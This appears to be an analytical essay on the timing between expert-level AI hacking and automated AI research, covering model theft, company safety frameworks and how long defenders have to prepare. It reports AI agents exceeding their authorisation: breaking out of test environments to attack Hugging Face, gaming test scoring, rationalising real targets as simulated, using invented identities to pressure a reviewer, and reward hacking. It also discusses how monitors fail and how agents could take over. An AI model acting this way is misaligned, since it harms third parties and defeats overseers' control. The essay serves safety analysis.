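The thief would still need chips. Suppose AI does all the research, and the speed of research depends equally on labour and on computing power for experiments, as Cotra assumes. A thief with a quarter of the victim's chips would have a quarter as many AI researchers and a quarter as much computing power for experiments, so its software research would go a quarter as fast. Theft could therefore help a large state or rival AI company catch up, but it wouldn't turn a criminal gang into a leading AI developer.

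The length of the gap affects whether companies can protect themselves in time. Clymer and colleagues expected defending models against the most capable attackers to take years of concerted effort. A six-year gap might be long enough, but a one-year gap probably wouldn't be.

Outsiders can also get into a restricted model without copying it. In April 2026, unauthorised users gained access to Anthropic's Mythos through a contractor, according to the OECD's *Unauthorized Access and Security Concerns Over Anthropic's Mythos AI Model* (2026). Tom's Hardware (2026) describes a chain of breaches at outside suppliers that made this possible. A company can cut off this kind of access once it notices, but it can't recall a stolen copy.

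### What attackers have done with AI

In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used the company's coding agent to spy on about thirty organisations in technology, finance, chemicals and government. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes this as the first publicly reported case of a largely autonomous cyberattack at scale outside a laboratory. The group tricked the agent into treating the work as defensive security testing. The agent then did an estimated 80–90% of the tactical work, from finding weaknesses to sorting the stolen data, and people stepped in at only a few decision points.

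Only a few of the attempted break-ins succeeded. The model also exaggerated its findings and invented some results, so people had to check its work. The group's tools were mostly unsophisticated and freely available, and outside analysts thought the operation was new in its coordination and number of targets.

Anthropic detected the campaign in September 2025, about seven months before the earliest plausible date for expert-level AI hacking, so misuse can begin before models reach expert level. A model that does mediocre work on thirty targets at once can already help a spy who needs only a few successes. It also helped that the attackers depended on a company's service. Anthropic could see what its model was doing, but it could not have monitored a stolen copy or an open-weight model running on the attackers' own machines.

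Future misuse may involve many more agents working together. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI's own agents had organised themselves by accident, and that OpenAI expects attackers to deploy groups of agents in the same way deliberately.

### What agents have done without being asked

That accident happened in July 2026, while OpenAI was testing several models' hacking ability with reduced safeguards. The agents were supposed to work separately, without internet access. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the agents found ways to communicate and get online, then broke into Hugging Face and parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. Greenblatt's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents were involved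 in the unauthorised communication over one week.

Nobody wanted the agents to attack Hugging Face. They were trying to pass ExploitGym, a test with 898 tasks, 198 of which no earlier OpenAI model had solved. Most of the agents had found a way to cheat and already had the right answers. But some had read that the scoring program might also check how they got those answers, so they kept attacking Hugging Face to find a way around that check. OpenAI's version had no such check, and the attack did not improve their scores.

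Woodward and Rogoyski object to saying that the models had "gone rogue". In their view, the models followed instructions to find complicated paths through computer systems, and the people who switched off the safeguards and failed to isolate the test are responsible. They are right about who was responsible, and better isolation would probably have prevented the attack. But their account omits some of what the agents wrote. One agent wrote that the attack was "arguably unauthorized" and continued anyway, while others called it unethical and refused to take part. At least some of the agents could therefore recognise the boundary that they or others crossed.

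OpenAI later found that the tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when a model ran with ChatGPT's normal instructions and supporting software. This is reassuring about ordinary products, but less so about automated research, which will take place inside AI companies, often with unreleased models and experimental set-ups.

AISI had a similar problem the same month. Its *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people or organisations outside the scope of the test. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented identities to pressure the person reviewing it. The reviewer refused, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

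AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, so they didn't break out of its test environment. It had also switched off the filters meant to prevent misuse, and in some runs a mistake in the instructions made the task seem impossible without going out of scope. But agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had everything they needed. AISI could not tell how far the agents understood that their targets were real.

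Nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs (21%) included an out-of-scope action, compared with one of GPT-5.6 Sol's 35 (3%). These rates are a poor guide to how the models would behave elsewhere because the runs weren't independent. One agent left accounts and instructions that later agents found and reused.

Anthropic found four incidents of its own, in which Claude models got into real outside systems during tests that were meant to have no internet access. A search of about 481 million transcripts found no others as severe, so such behaviour appears rare. In each case the agents worked alone and did not try to coordinate or hide what they did. Anthropic first concluded that the models had honestly mistaken the internet for a simulation, but later decided that they had interpreted the evidence in ways that let them continue. When researchers replayed the Mythos 5 incident with stronger signs that the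 targets were real, the model usually continued until the evidence was unmistakable.

In the espionage campaign, people chose the targets and AI did most of the work. In the 2026 tests, no malicious person was involved, but a difficult task, a persistent agent and a gap in the controls were enough to cause an attack. Restricting a model to trusted users helps against malicious people but not against this second danger, because the users in all the test incidents were the companies and institutes responsible for safety.

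### When those agents do the research

Agents that do AI research need access to things like the company's code, chips and training runs, which a test agent can do without. A company can limit what an agent does by limiting its permissions, but only if the agent can't give itself more. OpenAI's agents gained full administrator control of a cluster of research machines. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that they could also read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool.

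Clymer and colleagues describe what agents with that kind of control might do if they had harmful goals. They could run their own projects on chips meant for experiments, falsify the results of safety research, or add training data that gives the next model the same goals. They might also copy themselves to outside machines and continue to improve there. These possibilities depend on both hacking and research ability, because an agent that couldn't do research couldn't use stolen chips to build a better model, and one that couldn't hack would have to work within the permissions it was given.

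*Import AI 471* (Clark, 2026) quotes Cotra as saying that the Hugging Face incident feels more than halfway to an AI takeover that begins inside an AI company. Clark is especially worried that the agents coordinated quickly and sometimes sacrificed their own results to help the group. His concern about the direction of progress is reasonable, but the agents may have been much further from a takeover than "halfway" suggests. OpenAI's account describes them getting in each other's way, arguing about tactics and sometimes sabotaging the attack. They were also pursuing a test score, whereas taking over a company would require a goal that lasted beyond the test and an ability to hide from people for much longer.

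The way companies train models could make the problem worse. OpenAI found that some agents in one training run received rewards after exploiting flaws in their environment, and that this behaviour became more common. If agents also take over building training tasks, fewer people will be able to notice such flaws before they affect the next model.

People won't be able to read most of what automated researchers write. *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks* (Lermen, 2026) considers 10,000 agents that each produce 1,000 tokens a second, or nearly a trillion tokens a day in total. A thousand people reading full-time could read about a hundred million words a day, roughly one ten-thousandth of that output.

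Companies would therefore have to rely on other AI systems to monitor the agents. OpenAI says that if its current monitors had been running on the test, they would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. Anthropic's results are more worrying because one of its new monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident. That monitor relied on the model's written reasoning that the targets were simulated.

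Newer models may behave better, but the evidence is mixed, and a model can apparently stop one kind of misbehaviour while becoming more prone to another. In Anthropic's simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. In OpenAI's test, GPT-6 Astra did not attack the tempting infrastructure that GPT-5.6 Sol had often attacked. But AISI found in September that Astra attacked simulated software projects without authorisation more often than OpenAI's earlier models did.

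Redwood Research argues that, on the current path, AI will start improving itself while it still has the kind of misalignment that led to the Hugging Face attack. If the gap between expert-level hacking and automated research is short, this seems likely unless companies deliberately delay giving research to agents. A longer gap would allow several more generations of models and more chances to learn which fixes last.

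### Would faster research favour attack or defence?

Automated research would speed up general progress in coding and reasoning, which makes AI better at hacking but also helps defenders find and repair flaws. Whether this favours attackers depends partly on cost. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, argues that defenders may not be able to afford to run the most powerful models across all their systems, while an attacker can concentrate on a small part of them. At $168 per search, checking 10,000 systems would cost a defender $1.68 million, while an attacker could search just one for $168.

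This argument is weaker for software that many organisations share. The maker can search it for flaws once and send the fix to every customer, so the cost per customer may be tiny. The argument applies better to settings, passwords and custom programs, which differ from one organisation to the next.

Defenders also need very high reliability. In a contest run by the American defence research agency DARPA, one AI system found 77% of the flaws that the organisers had planted in 54 million lines of code and repaired 61%, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). If a program had ten serious flaws and an AI had an independent 61% chance of repairing each, it would have less than a 1% chance of repairing them all.

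| Share of flaws repaired | Chance that all ten are repaired |
|---|---|
| 61% | Under 1% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

An attacker almost always has a flaw left to find at the first level and usually has none at the last. This is one way that better AI could help attackers at first and defenders later. The calculation exaggerates the early advantage, because attackers with similar models would tend to find flaws that defenders had already fixed. It also leaves out new flaws, which is optimistic when AI is writing so much code.

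Defenders have had some successes. Woodward and Rogoyski report that Google's Big Sleep agent found a critical flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program, that only attackers had known about. Google gave warning early enough for the flaw to be fixed before anyone exploited it. Joshua Saxe, who used to lead AI security work at Meta, told ChinaTalk that AI had so far favoured defenders, but he also expected governments to turn open-weight models into powerful cyber weapons.

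Some organisations will benefit more than others from AI security tools. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) argues that even if AI lets well-equipped companies secure their software, many others will still depend on old programs and have too few security staff to use the new tools. Defenders may also lose access to these tools when they need them most. Irregular Warfare Initiative's *AI in Cyber Conflict* reports that when Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack on its network with Anthropic's models, the models' safeguards blocked the analysis, and Hugging Face had to use Chinese open-weight models instead.

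Faster research would not speed up every part of defence. Chan and colleagues note that people and institutions may take as long as ever to understand and respond to a new technology. An AI might find and repair a flaw in an hour, but a hospital might still wait weeks for a chance to restart the affected machines. The faster research goes, the more new attack methods could appear during those weeks, so attackers would probably gain more than defenders at first, even if defenders have the advantage in the end.

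Work on controlling AI agents may be harder to speed up than work on protecting networks. Lermen argues that automated research would favour improving AI systems' abilities over alignment, the work of making them behave as intended, because benchmarks can score gains in ability. A program can't easily check whether a model is honest, particularly if the model can detect that it is being tested. Automated research could therefore improve AI hacking faster than it produces ways to keep AI agents within their instructions.

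### The case for an early warning

If AI is going to be dangerous, it may be better for the danger to appear first as hacking, because people can see a break-in, investigate it and usually repair the damage. They would also see the danger while human researchers still control the next generation of models. Automated research gives no such public signal, and its first sign might be faster progress that shows up only in confidential data.

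The Hugging Face attack did get people's attention. OpenAI called it a "warning shot", paused some training and kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. *AI #179 Part 2* reports that a Democrat and a Republican in Congress cited it when they introduced an AI Kill Switch Act. *The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones* says the attack "might well be the jolt society needs", but also that most people still seem to be paying no attention.

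Others doubt that warnings work so well. *What Makes a Warning Shot?* argues that little about the attack was new. The Decoder reports that METR had already documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against users' intentions, left test environments or faked results. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* found that few people seemed ready to acknowledge the implications of OpenAI's disclosure soon after it was made.

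OpenAI missed earlier warnings too. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent communicating with others and getting online. On June 27, a security tool detected suspicious activity, but staff decided the test could continue. The agents broke into Hugging Face two weeks later. Anthropic's pre-release tests did not show that its models would behave as badly as they did.

The warning was unusually clear because the company that owned the agents could investigate and was willing to publish what it found. A commenter on Redwood Research's blog pointed out that an attacker running a similar system privately might never report an incident, and that the original developer might be unable to shut the system down. An agent trying to hide from people would also leave less evidence than one trying to cheat on a test. If no further warnings appear, that would therefore be weak evidence of safety.

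People could also wrongly conclude from a break-in that better security is enough. Better security would help against both criminals and misbehaving agents, but it wouldn't reveal why some agents continued after recognising that an attack was probably unauthorised. A company could secure its test environment and then give the same agents broad permissions to do research.

Some hacking incidents cause harm that can't be reversed. Hugging Face could repair its servers, but no company can undo the theft of a model that can do AI research. A successful attack on a hospital or power grid could also kill people before anyone learned from it. The early phase is most useful if the first failures happen in tests or at companies that can recover from them, and whether they do is largely a matter of luck.

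The argument is much stronger if the gap is long, because investigations take time. OpenAI published its full account of the Hugging Face incident in late August, three months after its staff first saw the agents misbehaving. Anthropic took about seven months to find an incident from January 2026, longer than the shortest forecast for the gap.

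## What do company safety rules require when each ability arrives?

AI companies' safety frameworks set capability thresholds, levels of ability at which the company has to add safeguards. Twelve companies had published a framework by 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Each company wrote its own rules and usually decides whether its own models have crossed a threshold.

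The table compares OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*.

| Company | Hacking threshold | AI research threshold | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | High: automates attacks on reasonably hardened targets, or the search for useful flaws. Critical: finds and exploits zero-days in many hardened systems, or plans and carries out new attacks on hardened targets | High: worth as much as giving every researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant. Critical: a superhuman research scientist, or a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 | High: safeguards before release. Critical: safeguards during development |
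| Anthropic | None | Can replace all research staff at a competitive cost, or progress is twice as fast, plausibly because of AI | Security research, full internal logs, alignment tests and outside review |
| Google DeepMind | Helps enough with high-impact attacks to add severe harm | Acceleration: progress much faster (for example, twice as fast) than in 2020–2024. Automation: can replace any Google team that improves AI, at similar cost | Safety review before release and, for research, before large-scale internal use |

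Anthropic's safety policy has no threshold for hacking. The policy, which took effect in July 2026 and which Anthropic still listed as current in December, covers chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research. In practice, Anthropic restricts its strongest hacking models. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that both Anthropic and OpenAI release some models to selected partners first. But Anthropic has published no rule for when such restrictions must begin, so outsiders can't tell whether it has applied them late.

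The research thresholds are also set at very different heights. Anthropic's top threshold is a doubling of the pace of progress, while OpenAI's is roughly a fivefold speed-up. Cotra's method gives a sense of the distance. If c is the growth that comes from training compute and s the growth that comes from software research, a fivefold pace with no change in compute requires

c + s′ = 5(c + s), so s′/s = 5 + 4c/s

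If c/s is between 0.5 and 1, reaching OpenAI's threshold would require software research to go 7 to 9 times as fast, which takes a labour uplift of 49 to 81. Doubling the pace, as Anthropic's threshold requires, takes an uplift of only about 6 to 9 by the same method. The comparison is rough because OpenAI counts the time between generations of models, while Anthropic looks at their overall ability. Still, a company could pass Anthropic's main research threshold and be far below OpenAI's.

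OpenAI's High level for research is much closer, though GPT-5.3 Codex reached High for hacking but not for research. With Astra, too, it was the hacking rating that made OpenAI change how it develops models.

Google has not reported crossing either of its research levels, and FutureSearch, which publishes AI forecasts, notes that the model card for Gemini 4 Argon lists both as not reached. FutureSearch puts the chance that Google reports a crossing before the end of 2027 at about 31%. Google and Anthropic both measure against a doubling, so it is odd that Anthropic has announced a crossing while Google is supposedly far from one. Google may be getting less help from AI, or it may be using a baseline from years when progress was faster.

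### OpenAI and the Critical rating

OpenAI's framework forbids the company from releasing a model rated High until it has sufficiently reduced the risks of release. A model rated Critical needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it. The Hugging Face attack is a good argument for the stricter rule because the models involved did their damage during a test.

OpenAI applied the Critical rules to Astra on August 7, when it could not yet rule out a Critical rating, according to *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Waiting for confirmation would have delayed them by more than three weeks. Acting early was probably the most useful part of OpenAI's approach to the threshold, because proof of a dangerous ability tends to arrive some time after the ability does.

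The new safeguards included isolated test environments, tighter limits on network access and tools, and stronger protection and encryption of the model's weights. OpenAI also paused any internal work with Astra that didn't yet meet the new standard. Eleven days later, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it reported that a significant number of those jobs were still on hold. It had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release.

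OpenAI also changed its monitoring. Before the Hugging Face attack, it focused on the uses it considered riskiest and did not monitor every training run in which a model could use tools. Now, detectors check a model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to AI investigators. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system flagging a concern. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to stop the activity if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest successful run on Zero Energy took over five hours, so a response within an hour should usually be soon enough to interrupt an attack of that kind, though it may be too late to stop an agent from sending out a password.

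All this is expensive. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of running the models it covers.

Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, reported that OpenAI's agents had again escaped a secure environment, despite the safeguards it had upgraded after the Hugging Face incident. A research model had gained limited internet access, and OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, about six weeks after introducing the stricter controls.

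OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes what changed after the second pause. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and OpenAI's strongest models constantly test the barriers around that training. A central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. A model must pass one review before it moves from research to staff use and another before release.

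It is unclear how much of this resulted from OpenAI's threshold. OpenAI attributed the August changes to both the Hugging Face attack and Astra's possible rating, and the September pause followed an escape. Even without a threshold, the attack might have led to many of the same measures. The framework couldn't supply safeguards that worked. The 2025 text requires OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards, and OpenAI was still working out many of the details after the model existed. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI is now rewriting the framework, most of which dates from 2023.

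Anthropic did not follow with its own pause. According to Axios, the company argues that its safeguards prevent the kind of misbehaviour that might call for one. That argument is hard to reconcile with the four incidents Anthropic found in its own tests, though those were less serious than the attack on Hugging Face.

### Anthropic and the doubling of progress

Anthropic's research threshold is met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five of theirs, or if AI progress has accelerated dramatically. The second condition requires that Anthropic observe or expect progress at twice the rate it would otherwise expect, and at twice the fastest rate it sustained over at least three generations of models before AI contributed much to that progress. Automation must also plausibly be a substantial cause, and the trend must seem likely to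 lead to even greater acceleration.

In Anthropic's example of doubling the rate of progress, a company normally triples its computing power each year, and better methods make that power go three times as far, for a 9-fold gain. Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one, which is an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). If computing power still only triples, better methods have to provide the remaining factor of 27, which is three years of normal progress in methods (3 × 3 × 3). Cotra's formula gives the same tripling of software research when software and compute contribute equally.

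Anthropic revised this definition in July to address a case where AI doubles the pace of progress but only offsets a slowdown. If ideas became so much harder to find that the pace would have halved without AI, the doubling would only restore the old pace. Anthropic decided that this would not meet the threshold, because there would be no particular reason to expect progress to accelerate sharply.

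That is reasonable if the purpose is to detect runaway improvement. It is less reassuring about sabotage, because a company in that position would already depend on AI for much of its research. Anthropic has a separate threshold for sabotage, which covers AI systems with extensive access to sensitive assets and some capacity for subterfuge. That threshold can apply well before research speeds up.

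Whether Anthropic had met the research threshold was one of the main safety disputes of 2026. In its August risk report, Anthropic concluded that it had not, but said it was "less confident in this assessment" than before, according to SiliconANGLE. METR looked at models from July 15 and found that Anthropic had plausibly crossed an early warning threshold. But METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from those models was low, so the disagreement was about how early to issue a warning.

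In early November, Anthropic wrote in its share sale documents that it "may imminently meet" the main threshold. A few days later, Cotra argued that Anthropic had already met it on the policy's own terms. The policy's wording supports Cotra's reading more than the estimates might suggest. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, which would put AI's own contribution at less than a doubling, but Anthropic's definition only requires AI to be plausibly a substantial cause of the doubling. An expected doubling also counts as much as an observed one.

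The best argument against Cotra's reading is that Anthropic may have been unusually slow in the period METR used for comparison. The policy calls for a comparison with Anthropic's fastest sustained progress before AI helped much, and that faster baseline would make a doubling harder to reach.

On November 10, Anthropic determined in an amended filing that it had met the threshold, based on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress (quoted in Zinner 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). A day earlier, in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, it had concluded with some uncertainty that this model did not meet the threshold. Zinner points out that both can be true, because the filing is about where Anthropic's research is heading and the system card is about a single model.

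This determination came nearly four months after the models that METR reviewed. The two thresholds differ, so Anthropic wasn't necessarily four months late. But the shortest forecasts put fully automated research about five months after expert-level hacking, and a dispute of this length would take up most of that time.

### What the determination changed

Anthropic does not have to stop when the threshold is met, but it must carry out ambitious projects on security against the best-resourced attackers, log all critical AI development work and use AI to search the logs for problems, and test its models' alignment systematically. It must also get an outside review of any risk report so redacted that readers can't judge its conclusions.

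Anthropic has promised to delay development in only two situations. In the first, it has a clear lead and good evidence that no competitor will soon have a similar model. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong argument for the model's safety, and Anthropic has not yet matched them. Neither situation seems to apply now. OpenAI's models are about as good as Anthropic's, and after two escapes, the evidence for OpenAI's safeguards doesn't look strong. Anthropic says it may pause in other circumstances, but it hasn't committed to that.

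Anthropic's earlier, stricter rules committed it to keeping the risk from its own models acceptable whatever other companies did. It dropped this commitment in February 2026, arguing that if careful developers pause alone, the least careful ones set the pace of development. The argument has some merit, because a pause at one company doesn't protect anyone from a model built at another. But every leading company can make the same argument, and if they all act on it, none of them will pause.

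Mowshowitz raises a broader worry in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that companies will change their thresholds once their models technically cross them. Anthropic changed its definition of the research threshold in April and again in July, and OpenAI began rewriting its framework just as Astra reached the top level. But some rewriting was overdue, and leaving the rules alone would have been no better. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. Anthropic did eventually declare the threshold met, even though the July wording gave it plenty of room to wait, but declaring this is much easier when it doesn't require stopping anything.

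### Thieves who arrive early

Any framework that ties its strongest protection of model weights to research ability has a timing problem, because AI that hacks at expert level came first and helps thieves. The tie to research ability seems natural because a stolen model becomes far more valuable once it can do AI research.

Suppose a company needs 24 months to secure its weights against the best attackers, and fully automated research arrives 15 months after expert-level hacking. If the company starts work when hacking arrives, it will finish nine months too late to protect its first models that can replace researchers. If it waits for automated research, it will finish 24 months too late. A longer gap between the two abilities helps only if the company starts before automated research arrives. With a six-year gap, a company that starts when hacking arrives will finish four years early, but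 one that waits for automated research will still be 24 months late.

OpenAI mostly avoids this mistake. It requires the same standard of security whether a model is rated High for hacking or for research, and one of its models reached High for hacking in early 2026. Its August measures for Astra strengthened the protection of weights because of hacking ability alone. OpenAI is right to let hacking ability trigger stronger security, but that doesn't establish that the security is good enough.

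Google's 2025 framework fits the criticism better, as it recommended stronger security for models at its research levels than at its hacking level.

Anthropic's policy is harder to judge. For models that reach the research threshold, it recommends security roughly at SL4, the fourth of five levels defined by the research organisation RAND. SL4 is meant to withstand most operations by leading state hackers. The policy has no hacking threshold, so a model's hacking ability doesn't directly trigger this recommendation. But Anthropic recommends the same level for models that could help create new biological or chemical weapons, and those models might come sooner. Anthropic also says that the security required depends on the strongest plausible attackers, so the standard should rise as attackers get better tools.

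A more serious weakness is that SL4 is a recommendation for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it can't commit to following it alone. At the research threshold, it commits instead to completing research projects on how to reach unprecedented security. These projects may be necessary, but they don't protect the company from state hackers while it is still looking for a way to stop them.

In May 2025, Anthropic wrote that the dangers from automated AI research generally don't depend on stolen weights, because the main concern is AI systems sabotaging the company from within. If so, late protection against theft would matter less. Sabotage doesn't require theft, and most thieves lack the chips to do much research with a stolen model, but large states have them. Anthropic no longer seems to rely on this argument, since its current policy recommends protection against theft by top-tier states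 at the threshold for automated AI research.

None of the three frameworks fully addresses the risk from other companies' models. OpenAI and Google base their hacking thresholds on what their own models can do, but a thief can use any company's model to steal weights. If a company's models were excellent at research but mediocre at hacking, they would not reach a hacking threshold, yet the company's weights would be in more danger once a rival's hacking model leaked. Anthropic's rule about the strongest plausible attackers comes closest to covering this risk, but it would be better as a firm requirement than as advice to the industry. A company could review its security whenever any model, including a competitor's, passes a test like Zero Energy.

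### One trigger for both abilities

The obvious fix is for companies to introduce the safeguards that both abilities require (protection of model weights, isolated test environments and monitoring of agents) as soon as either ability arrives. Expert-level hacking has arrived, so every company with models close to the best would have to introduce them now.

Such a rule would be easier to apply, because a company can test in a few days whether a model can take over a hardened network, and other people can repeat the test. By contrast, Anthropic and METR spent months trying to determine whether the pace of research had doubled, and most of the evidence is still secret. When two dangers call for the same safeguard, it makes sense to base the rule on the one that is easier to detect.

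Safeguards meant for automated research are already useful against hacking. An expert-level hacking model is worth stealing even if it can't automate research, and the agents that got out of OpenAI's test environments were hacking agents, not automated researchers. This weakens the objection that, if automated research is six years away, companies might spend those years guarding against a danger that doesn't exist yet, using a fifth more computing power on everything they monitor.

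Another objection to a single trigger is that it could hide the need for different safeguards for the two abilities. Limiting a hacking model to approved customers helps prevent misuse, but does nothing about agents doing research inside the company. For those agents, the company needs evidence that they don't have harmful goals, and limits on how much they can influence the training of their successors. Anthropic adds that by this stage AI systems may be producing much of the evidence about their own safety, so companies should consider whether the systems have manipulated it.

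A trigger at expert level might also be too late, whichever ability sets it off, because good security may take years to build. Anthropic's policy suggests adding earlier or more easily measured thresholds, with less demanding safeguards. The first completed cyber range might have served as an earlier threshold, but it came only about five months before OpenAI confirmed Astra's Critical rating. If safeguards take years to build, companies probably have to start on them based on a forecast. Anthropic's research threshold already allows for this by counting a doubling that the company expects, and OpenAI or Google could do the same for hacking.

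### Limiting automated research directly

Companies could also restrict what AI is allowed to do in research, regardless of its abilities. For example, agents might need a person's approval before they start a large training run, change training data or alter the systems that monitor them. Companies could apply these rules without estimating how much AI has accelerated progress.

Anthropic already has one rule that depends partly on how a model is used. Its risk reports must cover any internal model that it uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. The rule only requires reporting, and the analysis can come up to 30 days after Anthropic decides that an internal model poses significantly greater risks. If research is moving at twice its old pace, 30 days is enough for what used to be two months of progress.

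In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published during the September pause, OpenAI proposed a stronger rule, under which developers would have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, the kind of evidence-based argument used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI accepts that AI developers can't yet make one as rigorous, because each new level of ability brings behaviour that nobody predicted. Because the requirement would apply to every such run, a company couldn't avoid it by disputing whether a model had crossed a threshold.

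OpenAI then suggested rules for the whole industry. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), the company wants limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities. At each limit, developers would have to show that their safeguards are adequate before going further. The first check would cover how well people can monitor a model. OpenAI did not specify where the limit should be or what would count as passing.

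OpenAI also proposed using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as one way to decide when a model has reached a limit. Perplexity takes little compute to calculate and gives companies a common scale. On its own, it would be a poor guide to a model's ability to hack or automate AI research, because reinforcement learning can make a model much better at hacking or programming without making it better at predicting text. OpenAI intends to use other tests alongside perplexity, and it would have to rely mainly on those.

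The main objection to limiting automated research is competition. OpenAI says its pause hurt it competitively, and a company that keeps people in charge of every decision would fall behind one that doesn't. Brinsa notes that in September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the whole industry to slow down because AI was increasingly building its own successors. Two months later, his company announced that it had met its threshold and carried on. Amodei had asked for a joint slowdown, so this wasn't necessarily hypocritical, but it shows that a company's concern does little to constrain it when the others haven't agreed to slow down.

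Companies can also easily comply with limits on use without achieving their purpose. AI already writes most of the code at Anthropic, so a rule could hardly ban AI from research altogether. A rule that requires human approval can become meaningless, because someone who approves 500 proposals in an eight-hour day has less than a minute for each. A workable limit would probably have to cover a few important decisions, such as starting the most expensive runs, and leave agents free to do the rest.

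Enforcement would also be difficult. Anyone can see when a company releases a model, but not how much of its research it has given to agents. Outside inspectors would need access like METR's at Anthropic, and preferably more freedom to publish what they find. Sam McCandlish, who oversees Anthropic's compliance with its policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. An inspector who reported to a government could see the redacted details without passing them on to competitors, though the public would still have to trust the inspector.

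## How long do defenders have to prepare?

Defenders have two periods in which to prepare. The first is a head start of some months, from when a company gives selected users a powerful hacking model until attackers get something similar. A new head start begins with each big improvement, and each is long enough to repair the flaws that the newest model can find. The second is the gap between the arrival of expert-level hacking and the point when AI can do most AI research. Forecasters put this gap at anywhere from five months to about six years. Slower work, such as replacing old equipment, has to be done during the gap.

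### Time to spare

A simple formula shows whether a head start is long enough:

time to spare = diffusion lag − (time to find + time to fix + time to install)

The diffusion lag is the time between an ability appearing in the best closed models and appearing in open-weight ones. Defenders have that long to search the software for flaws, write and test repairs, and install them on every machine. If they finish in time, the repairs are in place before attackers who rely on open-weight models can find the flaws. If they take longer, machines are exposed for the extra time.

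Some attackers don't have to wait for an open-weight model. A state with its own expert hackers may find the flaw anyway, and a criminal with stolen or resold access to the closed model has no lag. The formula also assumes that defenders start work the day the closed model appears. A company outside the early-access programme starts later, unless someone with access checks its software.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

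AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, compared open-weight and closed models on the same hacking tasks and matched each open-weight model to the older closed model that performed most like it. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On The Last Ones, AISI's weakly defended network, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. Open-weight models released between January and September 2025 had trailed closed models by 6 to 10 months.

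The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also found that GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 in hacking ability. Lyptus put the lag at 5.7 months, according to The Decoder. Coincidentally, Lyptus also estimates that hacking time horizons double every 5.7 months. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses Epoch AI's index of hacking benchmarks to place a newer model, GLM-5.3.

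| Estimate | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, short tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI, simulated networks | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| CAISI, hacking tests | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| Lyptus, time horizons | Several | 5.7 months |
| Barry, hacking benchmarks | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

UK AISI / CAISI (2026), a joint UK and US government assessment, covered Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Kimi K3 finished The Last Ones in one of ten attempts and completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps when it was the leading public model in February, which suggests a lag of about five months. But Kimi K3 was much weaker at turning known flaws into attacks. In a test with 41 flaws in Chrome's V8 component, it never ran code of its choosing, while the best closed models did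 so for 20 flaws on average. How far an open-weight model lags therefore depends on which hacking skill is measured.

It is also unclear whether hacking ability spreads faster than other abilities. Epoch AI estimates that the average lag in general ability since January 2026 has been four months. That is shorter than Barry's figure for hacking, which suggests that hacking ability spreads more slowly. CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 suggest the opposite, because the model's general ability matched that of a closed model six months older.

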